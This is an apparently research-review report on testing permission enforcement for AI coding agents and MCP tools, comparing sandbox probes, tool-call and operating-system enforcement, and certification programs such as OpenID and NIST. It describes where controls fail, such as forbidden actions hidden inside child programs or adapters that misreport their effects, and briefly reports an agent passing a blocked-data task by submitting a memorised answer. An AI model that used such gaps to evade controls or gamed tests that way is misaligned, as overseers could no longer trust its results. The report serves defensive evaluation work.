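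| Adversarial | A forbidden operation by a less direct route, for example through a second program | Failure |
| Enablement | An operation that the policy permits | Success |

If a required probe gives the wrong result, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox and tries again in a new one, so the fault never counts against the agent. It also removes all traces of the probes before the agent begins.

The restrictions are ordinary Linux controls that also apply to every program the agent starts. The agent isn't told about them and sees only normal error messages.

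The probes run once, so they would miss a restriction that stopped working halfway through a task. They also cover only the bypasses the researchers thought of. The policy restricts where an agent can write but lets it read files anywhere in the sandbox, so passing the probes is no evidence that private files are safe. Davidovich and colleagues state that they measured how much the policy reduces performance, not how well it protects.

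### How 12 coding agents performed under stricter policies

Boundary-Bench takes its tasks from version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks in computer terminals, each with a solution written by a person and tests to check the result. Davidovich and colleagues paired 12 models with agent frameworks and ran each pair three times on every task under three policies:

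- **Control:** The agent has administrator rights, full internet access and permission to write anywhere.
- **Non-root:** The agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strict:** The agent can also reach only a fixed list of 205 internet domains, and can write only to its workspace and a few temporary folders. The researchers based this policy on controls in a US government security standard.

The table shows the share of trials in which each agent passed a task's tests and the change in cost from the control policy to the strict one.

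| Model and agent framework | Control | Non-root | Strict | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
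| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |

Every agent did worse and cost more under the strict policy than under the control. Four agents scored slightly higher under the strict policy than under the non-root one, although the strict policy only adds restrictions. This is probably due to chance, so small differences in the table mean little.

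Part of each loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks require something the strict policy forbids, such as installing a program in a protected folder. The researchers showed that the other 82 tasks were still possible, but had to write new solutions for 32 of them. On the 82 possible tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 7.1 to 18.3 on all 89.

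The agents seldom gave up early under the restrictions. Across the 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. In a closer study of two tasks, the median cost of a run with GPT-5.6 Luna roughly tripled. Nearly all of the increase came from building workarounds that the policy allowed, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent couldn't install it.

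The study also shows that a task's own tests can mislead. On five tasks, the tests looked for a program only in the usual system location or made a similar assumption, so they could reject valid work done in the agent's workspace. Correcting the tests for one task raised its success rate under the strict policy from 0% to 80.6%. On a task that required data from a blocked website, the agent passed 13 trials by submitting the expected number, which the model may have memorised. Someone who judged the sandbox by those passes would have concluded that the block had failed.

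Ordinary tasks are also a weak test of a sandbox. Among the trials under the strict policy with complete records, only a third (675 of 2,051) included a blocked action. The other two thirds provide almost no evidence about whether the restrictions worked, so the separate probes are necessary.

### Eight properties and five configurations

Liu's benchmark tests the software that controls an agent's tool calls. It defines eight properties that this software should have:

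| Property | What a violation could look like |
|---|---|
| A description can't grant permission | A tool's description says the agent may delete the minutes, and the software allows it |
| Approval can't replace permission | The user clicks "yes", and an action that nobody has granted goes ahead |
| The check covers the resource that the call will really touch | The request names the minutes, but the tool opens a letter |
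| Permission belongs to a particular caller | One member's agent uses another member's permission |
| Permission covers a particular tool, resource and period | The agent deletes a file after the user has revoked its permission |
| Managed data transfers respect limits on the source and destination | Private data goes to a tool that isn't meant to receive it |
| Every refusal leaves its own record | The log contains only an entry from an earlier call |
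| Messages and approvals count only in their proper context | The agent reuses one approval for a second deletion |

The 18 violations and 25 legitimate workflows are scripts that run in a small simulated environment, which tracks what each call actually reads, writes or sends. The scores depend on those effects. A violation that has no effect counts as prevented even if the software didn't log a refusal, because Liu scores the software's records separately.

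Liu ran all 43 cases on five configurations:

| Configuration | Violations that succeeded | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only, with no permission checks | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Checks on the connection and on ownership; the operator approves every prompt | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same checks; the operator declines every risky action | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| All eight properties, in one central program called HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
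| All eight properties, split between a gateway and a service | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The second configuration blocked one legitimate workflow because it checked who owned a file but not whether the owner had given someone else permission to read it. The third prevented most violations by refusing nearly half of the legitimate work.

In the third configuration, one violation was inconclusive. The script was supposed to reuse an approval, but the operator had declined the legitimate first request, so none existed. Liu did not count this as a success for the checks.

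A separate test with GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed that scripts are needed. Planted material reached the model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never pursued the attacker's goal, so there was no attack for the checks to stop.

### Removing one check at a time

To find out which checks were responsible for HCP's perfect score, Liu made 16 copies of the program, removed a different check from each and reran all 43 cases on every copy. If a violation now succeeds, the missing check was necessary to stop it. This method is called ablation.

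| Result of removing the check | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 18 violations succeeded | 9 |
| None succeeded, but an extra test aimed at that check revealed a failure | 6 |
| No violation succeeded, but the records of refusals were missing | 1 |

Removing the check that matches each call with a permission had the largest effect, letting six violations succeed. Removing the check for expired approvals did not change the main results, because none of the 18 violations was blocked by that check alone, but an extra test with an expired approval exposed the gap. A program missing any one of six checks could have earned a perfect score on the 18 violations. Removing a seventh, the approval check, also let no violation succeed, but it left three trials inconclusive because the program no longer issued the approval request they needed.

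Software testers call this technique mutation testing and use it to find out whether their tests detect faults. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, applied it to software that keeps an agent's chat window up to date. Their first 11 checks passed a correct program and failed a thoroughly broken one. But the same checks also passed a program without its main protection against duplicate events, partly because another safeguard happened to stop the duplicates.

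Xu and Tao added a check for this fault, froze the suite and tested it on ten new faults specified by someone who hadn't designed the tests. The suite caught five. Of the other five, three had no effect on any test input, and two changed internal data that the checks couldn't observe. The faults were chosen to challenge the suite, so 50% isn't an estimate of the share of ordinary faults it would catch.

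This result calls for caution about the 16 ablations, because Liu chose both the checks to remove and the extra tests that revealed their absence. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on another control program for agents, in which 43 tests detected all five removals. According to the paper, five removals are too few to establish that the tests are adequate. Ablation also can't reveal a check that the developer never wrote, because there is nothing to remove.

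### Why the trusted adapter matters

HCP connects to each tool through an adapter, code that reports which permissions a call needs and which resource it will access. Liu assumes these reports are accurate. If an adapter reports that it will read the March minutes and then opens a private letter, HCP will check the permission for the minutes and allow the call. HCP doesn't sandbox its adapters, so a malicious one running in the same process could tamper with HCP's data.

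This assumption is hard to rely on with unfamiliar tools, given how many mismatches audits of server code have found. In Liu's tests with real MCP servers, every configuration let the agent copy a secret to a file if the secret's label was missing or wrong. The score of 18 out of 18 is good evidence that HCP applies its rules correctly to accurate information, but not that it can control a tool that misreports what it does.

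### Enforcing rules at the tool call or in the operating system

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared enforcement at the tool call, where the model's requests can be checked, with enforcement in the operating system, where the actions of the resulting programs can be monitored. They took 38 rules from the instruction files that 15 software projects supply to coding agents. A typical rule requires the agent to run the project's tests before saving a change to the version history.

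For each rule, an agent produced five traces (recorded sequences of realistic work). Two followed the rule and three broke it, for a total of 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. In one of the three violations, the agent requested the forbidden action directly, while in the other two the action happened inside a program that the agent started.

The researchers replayed each trace under five enforcement systems and let an agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged the outcome. A violation counted as correctly handled if the system noticed it and the agent then complied. A compliant trace counted as correctly handled if the system didn't wrongly interfere.

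| System | Enforcement point | Violations handled correctly | Compliant traces handled correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that judges each call | Tool call | 44 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching | Tool call | 38 of 114 | 48 of 76 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | Tool call | 41 of 114 | 52 of 76 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | Operating system | 27 of 114 | 75 of 76 | 53.7% |
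| ActPlane | Operating system | 86 of 114 | 58 of 76 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would handle all 76 compliant traces correctly and score 40%, so the three tool-call systems did only slightly better than no enforcement.

But the overall score depends on both enforcement and how the agent responds to it. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations, and the version without explanations detected 75.4%. Their overall scores differ so much because agents usually complied after an explanation such as "run the tests first" and usually didn't after a bare refusal. The detection rates are a better comparison of the two enforcement points. The tool-call systems detected 34% to 40% of violations, about half the rate of either version of ActPlane.

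All the systems performed similarly on direct violations but differed on indirect ones. The tool-call systems caught almost no violations in which the forbidden action was hidden inside something that looked harmless. This supports the case for enforcement in the operating system, although Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of violation that ActPlane was designed to catch.

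ActPlane can detect a violation without preventing it. It can block an action, stop the program afterwards or only notify the agent. The researchers drew the 38 rules from a set of 607, in which two thirds of the enforcement clauses only notify the agent. A trace can therefore count as correctly handled even if the forbidden action took place before the agent corrected itself.

The test also depends on how well a language model translated each English rule into a form the system could enforce. When the researchers let the model revise the rules behind ActPlane's 28 missed violations, the revised rules caught 26 of them. But the model had seen the evidence from those same traces, so the result doesn't show how the revised rules would perform on new traces.

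Tool-call enforcement can work well if each tool has a known effect. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks proposed calls against a formal policy. In simulated customer-service tasks, agents without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. The guard blocked every call that the policy denied, and task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But *LEANGUARD* lists shell commands among the tools whose effects the guard can't determine.

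Enforcement by the operating system also has limits. On a separate set of 361 safety tasks, ActPlane reduced unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. The remaining cases included harmful chat messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside a separate service. An agent that deletes the club's minutes through a remote MCP server would present the same problem, because the deletion happens on another machine.

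### Testing whether the agent needed a permission

Aletheia tests whether a task requires each permission requested in a project's instruction file. A language model turns the requests into a list of permissions. A file that requests three permissions then needs four runs, one with all of them and one for each permission removed.

If C is the full set of permissions, C − p is the set without permission p, and A is the access that a set allows, then:

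p is unnecessary ⇔ both runs pass the tests and A(C − p) ⊊ A(C)

The second condition is that removing a permission must reduce the agent's access. If the agent can still read the whole folder, removing its permission to read the March minutes has no effect, so a successful run would not show whether it needed that file.

In the evaluation, *Aletheia* flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and 3 of 85 benign ones (3.5%). On the benign files, a test took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. These results come from one model and one task, renaming a function in a small program. Almost any request to send data elsewhere is unnecessary for that task, which made malicious requests unusually easy to detect. A legitimate instruction to publish a finished program would also be unnecessary for that task.

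Aletheia may fail to flag a permission that the agent didn't need, because the second run can fail if the agent chooses a bad plan or runs out of steps. A user also can't safely remove every permission that Aletheia flags. If either of two editing tools would be enough, Aletheia may find each one unnecessary, but the agent can't do the work if both are removed.

Because Aletheia relies on the sandbox to withhold each permission, probes like those in Boundary-Bench would be a useful check before the comparison.

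*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. It removes an action instead of a permission, and it generates tasks to suit each skill, so its results don't all depend on one task. It found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%). One skill was supposed to chart a user's working sessions from local records, but it also included instructions to send the report and details of the computer to an outside recipient. SkillScope's definition of an excessive action is broader than Aletheia's because it also includes actions that the user's request didn't authorise, even if the task can't succeed without them.

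### The four designs compared

| Design | What it compares | Oracle | Does it need a live model? | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-Bench | The sandbox's behaviour with its policy, before each run | A list of operations that should fail or succeed | Not for the probes, but the performance results do | Restrictions that fail later, bypasses that no probe tries, and exposure of private files |
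| Liu's benchmark | Five configurations, and copies of HCP with one check removed | The expected effects of each scripted case | Not for the main tests or ablations | Adapters that misreport what they do, and missing checks that no test case covers |
| ActPlane's benchmark | Enforcement at the tool call and in the operating system | The known status of each trace, and a language model's judgement of the outcome | Yes | Whether a forbidden action took effect before the agent corrected itself |
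| Aletheia | The same task with and without one permission | Tests of the finished work | Yes | Whether the sandbox enforces the permissions, and whether other tasks need them |

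## What would a credible conformance program need?

A conformance program turns test results into a public statement that customers can rely on. Someone has to decide who runs the tests, which results to publish and when a result is no longer valid. Long-running programs for sign-in software, encryption and Android phones each make these decisions differently.

### OpenID: developers test their own products

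OpenID Connect is a protocol, built on OAuth, that lets people sign in to one service with an account at another. Its standards body, the OpenID Foundation, has certified products since 2015. According to the foundation's *What is Self-Certification*, developers run its test suite on their own product and declare that the product conforms to a profile, a named set of requirements. This is quicker and much cheaper than hiring an outside tester. The foundation accepts that the result is only as trustworthy as the developer, who has an interest in passing. But a developer who makes a false declaration risks its reputation and may be liable to customers who relied on the declaration.

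The OpenID Foundation's *Submission of Results for OP Certification* requires developers to submit a declaration naming the versions of the product and the test suite. Someone who works for the developer must sign it, not an outside consultant. The foundation publishes the full test logs of every successful application. Results with warnings still qualify, whereas the official MCP suite's automated runs treat a warning as a failure.

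A certification doesn't expire. It shows the date of the test, and customers have to judge whether an old result still applies to the product they are buying.

Under the OpenID Foundation's *Certification Conformance Testing Disclosure and Reporting Policy*, a developer's status becomes public only when the foundation accepts its certification. If a product isn't on the list, a customer can't tell whether it failed or its developer never applied. The policy makes an exception for regulated sectors such as banking, where the body in charge of the sector can obtain the total numbers of passes and failures, and can see named results if the developer agrees.

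Certified products can still have security flaws. In *Security Analysis of Real-Life OpenID Connect Implementations*, Fries (2020) tried known attacks on 14 certified products. Five of the eight products that accept sign-ins from elsewhere were vulnerable, as were two of the six that manage users' accounts. The certification tests may not have covered these attacks, or the products may have changed since they were certified. After Fries reported the flaws, two projects fixed them, three planned to, and one kept its behavior to stay compatible with other software.

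Some of the faults were outside the certified code. Fries had to add another module to run one certified library, and that module never called the library's check on sign-in tokens. As with the MCP SDKs, a good result for a library doesn't cover the code other developers build around it.

A test suite can also repeat a mistake in the standard. In September 2024, researchers at the University of Stuttgart privately reported that several OpenID and OAuth specifications were ambiguous about which server a signed message was meant for. An attacker might have exploited this ambiguity even in a product that followed the specifications. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the foundation corrected its specifications and certification tests, and that it knew of no attacks.

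*Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (Jones, 2026) recounts that the tests needed correcting because they allowed a message to name several recipients. The certification team had at one point planned to require servers to accept such messages, according to *proposed new FAPI certification test*, a discussion of OpenID's rules for banking and similar services. A program that tests only against the written standard can't detect this kind of error, so the foundation also pays for separate security analyses of its main specifications.

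### NIST: accredited laboratories and certificates that lapse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a Canadian agency rely on outside laboratories to test the cryptographic modules they validate, which are hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation* describes how a vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test a module. The two agencies then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, which names the module's version and the environment in which the laboratory tested it.

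These certificates have a limited life. NIST's *Validated Modules* and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) distinguish three statuses:

| Status | Typical reason | Consequence for US government agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The module passed, and the certificate is up to date | They can use the module in new systems |
| Historical | The certificate is more than five years old, or the rules have changed | They should keep it out of new systems, but may accept the risk in old ones |
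| Revoked | The module has a security flaw, or the vendor supplied false information | They can't cite the certificate as evidence of compliance |

A module that contains another validated module becomes historical when the inner one does, even if its own certificate is newer. Rule changes can also affect many products at once. For example, NIST planned to make every certificate under the previous version of its standard historical after 21 September 2026.

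If someone reports a flaw in a validated module, the agencies and the laboratory investigate. The agencies can then revoke the certificate, add a warning to it or leave it alone. They may also tell the laboratory's accreditor that the laboratory may have fallen short, and a suspended laboratory can't submit new work. The laboratory's standing therefore depends partly on the quality of its tests.

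The main weakness is delay. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a record of NIST's queue, shows that one module from Amazon Web Services had spent at least 377 days there by 5 June 2026, 329 of them waiting for its review to begin. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists 299 modules in the process later that month.

Such delays can weaken security. When a vendor fixes a flaw, it creates a new version that the old certificate doesn't cover. According to NIST, the vulnerable version may remain validated until the agencies have processed the correction. NIST also treats unvalidated encryption as no protection. A government agency may therefore have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a corrected version that isn't validated yet.

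### Android: a commercial reason to pass

Google publishes the requirements for an Android-compatible device and a free Compatibility Test Suite, which device makers run themselves. A pass applies to a particular build of a device's software. Anyone can use Android's open-source code, but a maker needs to pass to get a license to install Google's app store. This gives makers a stronger reason to take part than a voluntary badge would.

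Android's Compatibility Test Suite includes tests to check that apps can't use protected functions without the required permission. The same tests work on phones from different makers because Android's permissions have the same names and meanings on all of them. Coding agents and MCP servers have no common set of permissions.

### Early work on agents

The OpenID Foundation has begun to organize tests for MCP software. OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* describes an event in which companies try their products against one another's, with results due between 7 and 9 December 2026. The organizers want to show that a business can choose its own MCP software and still control access through common standards. There are three sets of tests:

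| Test | What has to work |
|---|---|
| Client identification | A client publishes details about itself, and the authorization server looks them up |
| Token-based access | A server tells a client where to get a token, and the client gets one there and uses it |
| Company-managed access | A company's own sign-in system gives its staff access to another organization's server |

After each test, the companies record which of their partner's features worked. The foundation accepts the records only if they don't contradict one another, and it plans to publish them all after the event.

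This is a useful test of whether products work together, but a weak one of whether they enforce limits. A participant needs only one checked box in its final table to succeed. An MCP server can get the box for token-based access by correctly publishing the document that tells clients where to get a token. The forms have rows for scopes, but participants can qualify without passing them. The steps for a server include refusing a request that has no token, but not refusing one whose valid token lacks the right scope.

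The final tables can also hide failures. A feature gets a check if it worked with one partner, even if it failed with others. A blank can mean that the feature failed or that no partner could test it. Readers have to check the individual records to find out which.

In February 2026, NIST also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity center asked for comments on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorization. This work concerns what the standards should require, and laboratories can't test products against them until that is settled.

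### A policy that software can read

A tester needs a written policy to compare with a product's behavior. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for MCP servers, based on Android's permissions. It leaves out permissions that make sense only on a phone and adds some for desktop computers, such as running commands and reading the clipboard.

Each server comes with a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs. When starting the server, the user turns each capability into a specific permission, for example by choosing a folder. AgentBound then runs the server in a container with only those permissions. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run.

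For the club's minutes, the manifest would list only the capability to read files, and the user would choose the minutes folder. A tester could then check the server against a stated limit. Huang and colleagues had to infer such limits from descriptions and settings, so some of their findings were open to dispute.

Writing manifests by hand takes time, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them from each server's code and documentation. The drafts for 296 popular servers cost about $99 in total, including a second set that used Android's original permissions.

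They then asked the developers of 96 servers whether the drafts were right. Seventeen developers accepted the draft, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 didn't reply. The study's headline accuracy of 80.9% is 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions. With so few decisions, the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 92%, even if the developers who answered were typical.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. The drafts agreed with these on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%), but matched completely for only 28 servers. The percentage is high partly because many of the decisions were easy, such as whether a server needs the camera. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the draft left out a capability that the researcher had included, which would cause over-blocks. In the other six, the draft included an unnecessary capability, which would cause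 over-allows.

A drafted manifest is also a questionable standard for a test, because the models base it on what the code does. If a server reads files it has no good reason to read, the draft may permit this, and the server would pass. Someone still has to decide what the server should be allowed to do. Bühler and colleagues intend developers to review each draft, but a developer may not want to question their own design.

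The manifests mostly describe resources on the user's machine. A tool that reads the minutes through a remote service and a tool that deletes them both need only a network connection. AgentBound also can't stop a server from misusing a permission it has. In tests on 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers, it stopped the attacks from eight and some of those from a ninth. The remaining attacks needed no permissions beyond those in the manifest.

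### Eight more requirements

Besides a policy that software can read, the existing programs and the published studies of agents support eight requirements:

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| A fixed meaning for each rule | NIST lets laboratories ask what a requirement means, and Li wrote a reference policy about effects |
| A named version and mode | OpenID Foundation and NIST both require versions, and Gemini CLI's rules failed only in certain modes |
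| Controls | Li and Jing confirmed that harmless actions worked, and Boundary-Bench probes every sandbox before a run |
| Both error rates | Li and Liu counted legitimate work that the checks stopped as well as violations that succeeded |
| New tests after updates | Claude Code had a second symbolic link flaw after Anthropic fixed the first |
| Independence | NIST requires an accredited laboratory |
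| A dispute procedure | The MCP project sets aside disputed tests until its maintainers reach a decision |
| Coordinated disclosure | Jones describes private warnings before publication, and Li gave vendors 90 days |

No existing program for agents meets all of these requirements, and some of them conflict. For instance, an independent test takes longer than a vendor's own, so it is harder to repeat after every update.

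### Agreeing on what a rule means

Rules that look alike can work differently across products, as ask rules do in Claude Code and Docker's agent software. A program that covers both has to decide whether to test each product against its own documentation or against one shared definition of the rule.

Testing each product against its vendor's documentation is fair to the vendor, but two products with the same certificate could then protect users very differently. A vendor could also turn a failure into a pass by documenting the behavior that failed. One shared definition of each permission would let customers compare products, but vendors whose software didn't fit it would have to change the software or fail. OpenID's profiles are a compromise, since developers choose which named set of requirements to meet and the certificate states their choice.

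Even a detailed standard leaves questions open, so NIST publishes guidance on how to interpret its requirements and keeps revising it. All laboratories can then apply the same interpretation, and a vendor can't gain an advantage by choosing a more lenient laboratory.

Vendors also need a way to challenge requirements they think are wrong. In *private_key_jwt audience requirements*, a public discussion, a developer objected to an OpenID rule about message recipients after a new release of the test suite began to warn about software that broke it. The developer argued that clients had no way to find out which value a server expected. On a later call, no one in the working group objected to changing the wording. Because the rule, the warning and the objection were all public, other developers could see why the wording changed.

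### Products change faster than anyone can certify them

Claude Code has recently advanced by about one version number a day. At that pace, a review as long as the Amazon module's would finish more than 370 versions after it began, so customers would get a certificate for software that the vendor had replaced long ago.

The best reply to this objection is to automate the tests and repeat them for every release. SDK maintainers already run the official MCP suite whenever their code changes. NIST puts most small changes in separate queues that it expects to move faster. According to ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, NIST also published a draft guide in 2026 on automating parts of its review, because the program had struggled to keep up with product cycles.

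Automated tests can show whether an update has brought back a known failure, but they can't rule out new kinds of failure. A person also has to check whether the expected results are still right, since vendors change their documented rules as well as their code.

Online services are harder still, because many have no version number. The OpenID Foundation accepts a date instead, such as "as of June 2021". A customer can't tell from the date whether the service has changed since.

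None of these programs adequately handles a product that changes every day. Customers can have a recent result from the vendor or an older one from an independent laboratory, and they could reasonably want both.

### Vendors can fit a public suite

A vendor that knows the tests can fix those cases and leave similar ones unfixed. This can happen without bad faith, because developers naturally work on the failures they can see, and a perfect score gives them little reason to look for others. Sun and colleagues found 32 gaps in two MCP SDKs that had failed no checks in the official suite.

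Reporting both error rates prevents the crudest way of fitting a product to the security tests, which is to refuse nearly everything. A program can also keep adding tests. The OpenID Foundation may write new ones when it notices defects in products that developers are testing, so later applicants face a harder suite. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the suite misses, as Fries did.

Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for vendors to tailor their frameworks to them. But vendors also couldn't check the tests against the standard or prepare an objection, and outsiders couldn't find mistakes in them. Such mistakes can matter for security, as the OpenID tests that allowed several recipients show.

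Continually adding new cases to a public test suite helps but is not enough, because a vendor can always tune its framework to pass the current version. A perfect score is strong evidence only about the cases in the suite.

### Who should run the tests?

Under self-certification, vendors test their own products, and they have the most to gain from a pass. An accredited laboratory is more independent, but the vendor chooses and pays it. At the MCP event, the testers are other companies, which may be partners or competitors of the company they are testing. Researchers can also have a stake in the result, since Li and Liu each tested a checker of their own design.

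Each program has some protection against this. NIST's staff review the laboratory's report, and anyone can read OpenID's logs. Publishing the evidence makes it riskier for a tester to report a false result, though it doesn't make the tester neutral.

Independence also costs money, which matters because volunteers maintain many MCP servers. The OpenID Foundation keeps its fees low and certifies qualifying open-source projects for free. Even so, a voluntary program may reach only a few developers. When Bühler and colleagues asked developers to review a short list, 74% didn't answer.

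### Publishing failures without helping attackers

An attacker can use a detailed report of a failed permission test to get past the permission. The usual safeguard is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

Jones, who helped handle the 2024 flaw in the OpenID and OAuth specifications, describes the response. The researchers reported the flaw on 20 September 2024. Within two weeks, the people who wrote the main affected specifications knew about it, and the foundation had identified banking and insurance networks that might be at risk. It privately notified those networks and their vendors in November and December. It also corrected two specifications without explaining the change, so that the new text wouldn't reveal the flaw. By the time the foundation told the public on 25 February 2025, developers had updated their products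 and services.

Correcting the remaining standards was much slower. The group had hoped to finish quickly, but in May 2026, 20 months after the report, an important OAuth correction was still awaiting publication and holding up other specifications. In the meantime, a conformance program would have had to decide whether to test against the published text or the planned correction. OpenID changed its tests early, which protected users sooner.

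OpenID doesn't name the developers whose products fail. This encourages developers to use the suite and gives attackers less information, but customers may keep using a product without knowing that it failed. Giving totals to the body in charge of a sector helps it follow progress but doesn't help individual customers.

The hardest case is a product that no one maintains. Coordinated disclosure is inadequate there because it depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. Two of the eight projects in Li's study had stopped accepting changes, so waiting for a fix may achieve nothing. Publishing the details would let attackers use them against the remaining users, but withholding them would give those users less reason to switch. The best compromise is probably a warning that names the product and the broken limit but omits the method, although attackers would still learn where to look.

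### A certificate is not a guarantee of safety

A certificate records that one version of a product passed certain tests on a certain date. Customers may take it to mean much more. Fries, for example, chose certified OpenID products partly because certification makes them more trusted, and then found flaws in several.

NIST tries to prevent this misunderstanding by stating what its certificates don't cover. It doesn't endorse the modules, check the vendor's description of them or assess their supply chain. A product that contains a validated module isn't itself validated. NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and to compare the letter with the public record.

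A program can also control how companies advertise their results. The OpenID Foundation's *Trademark Usage Policy* (2026) binds certified developers licensed to use the foundation's marks. This gives the foundation some legal influence over claims that go beyond the tests.

The misunderstanding could be worse for agents because the user or an organization usually writes part of the policy. A certified product would correctly enforce even a rule that lets an agent delete every file on the computer.

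The best approach is a certificate that names the version, mode and policy tested, and the kinds of harm the tests didn't cover. This helps buyers who read the certificate but does little for people who only see a badge on a website, a problem that no existing program has adequately solved.
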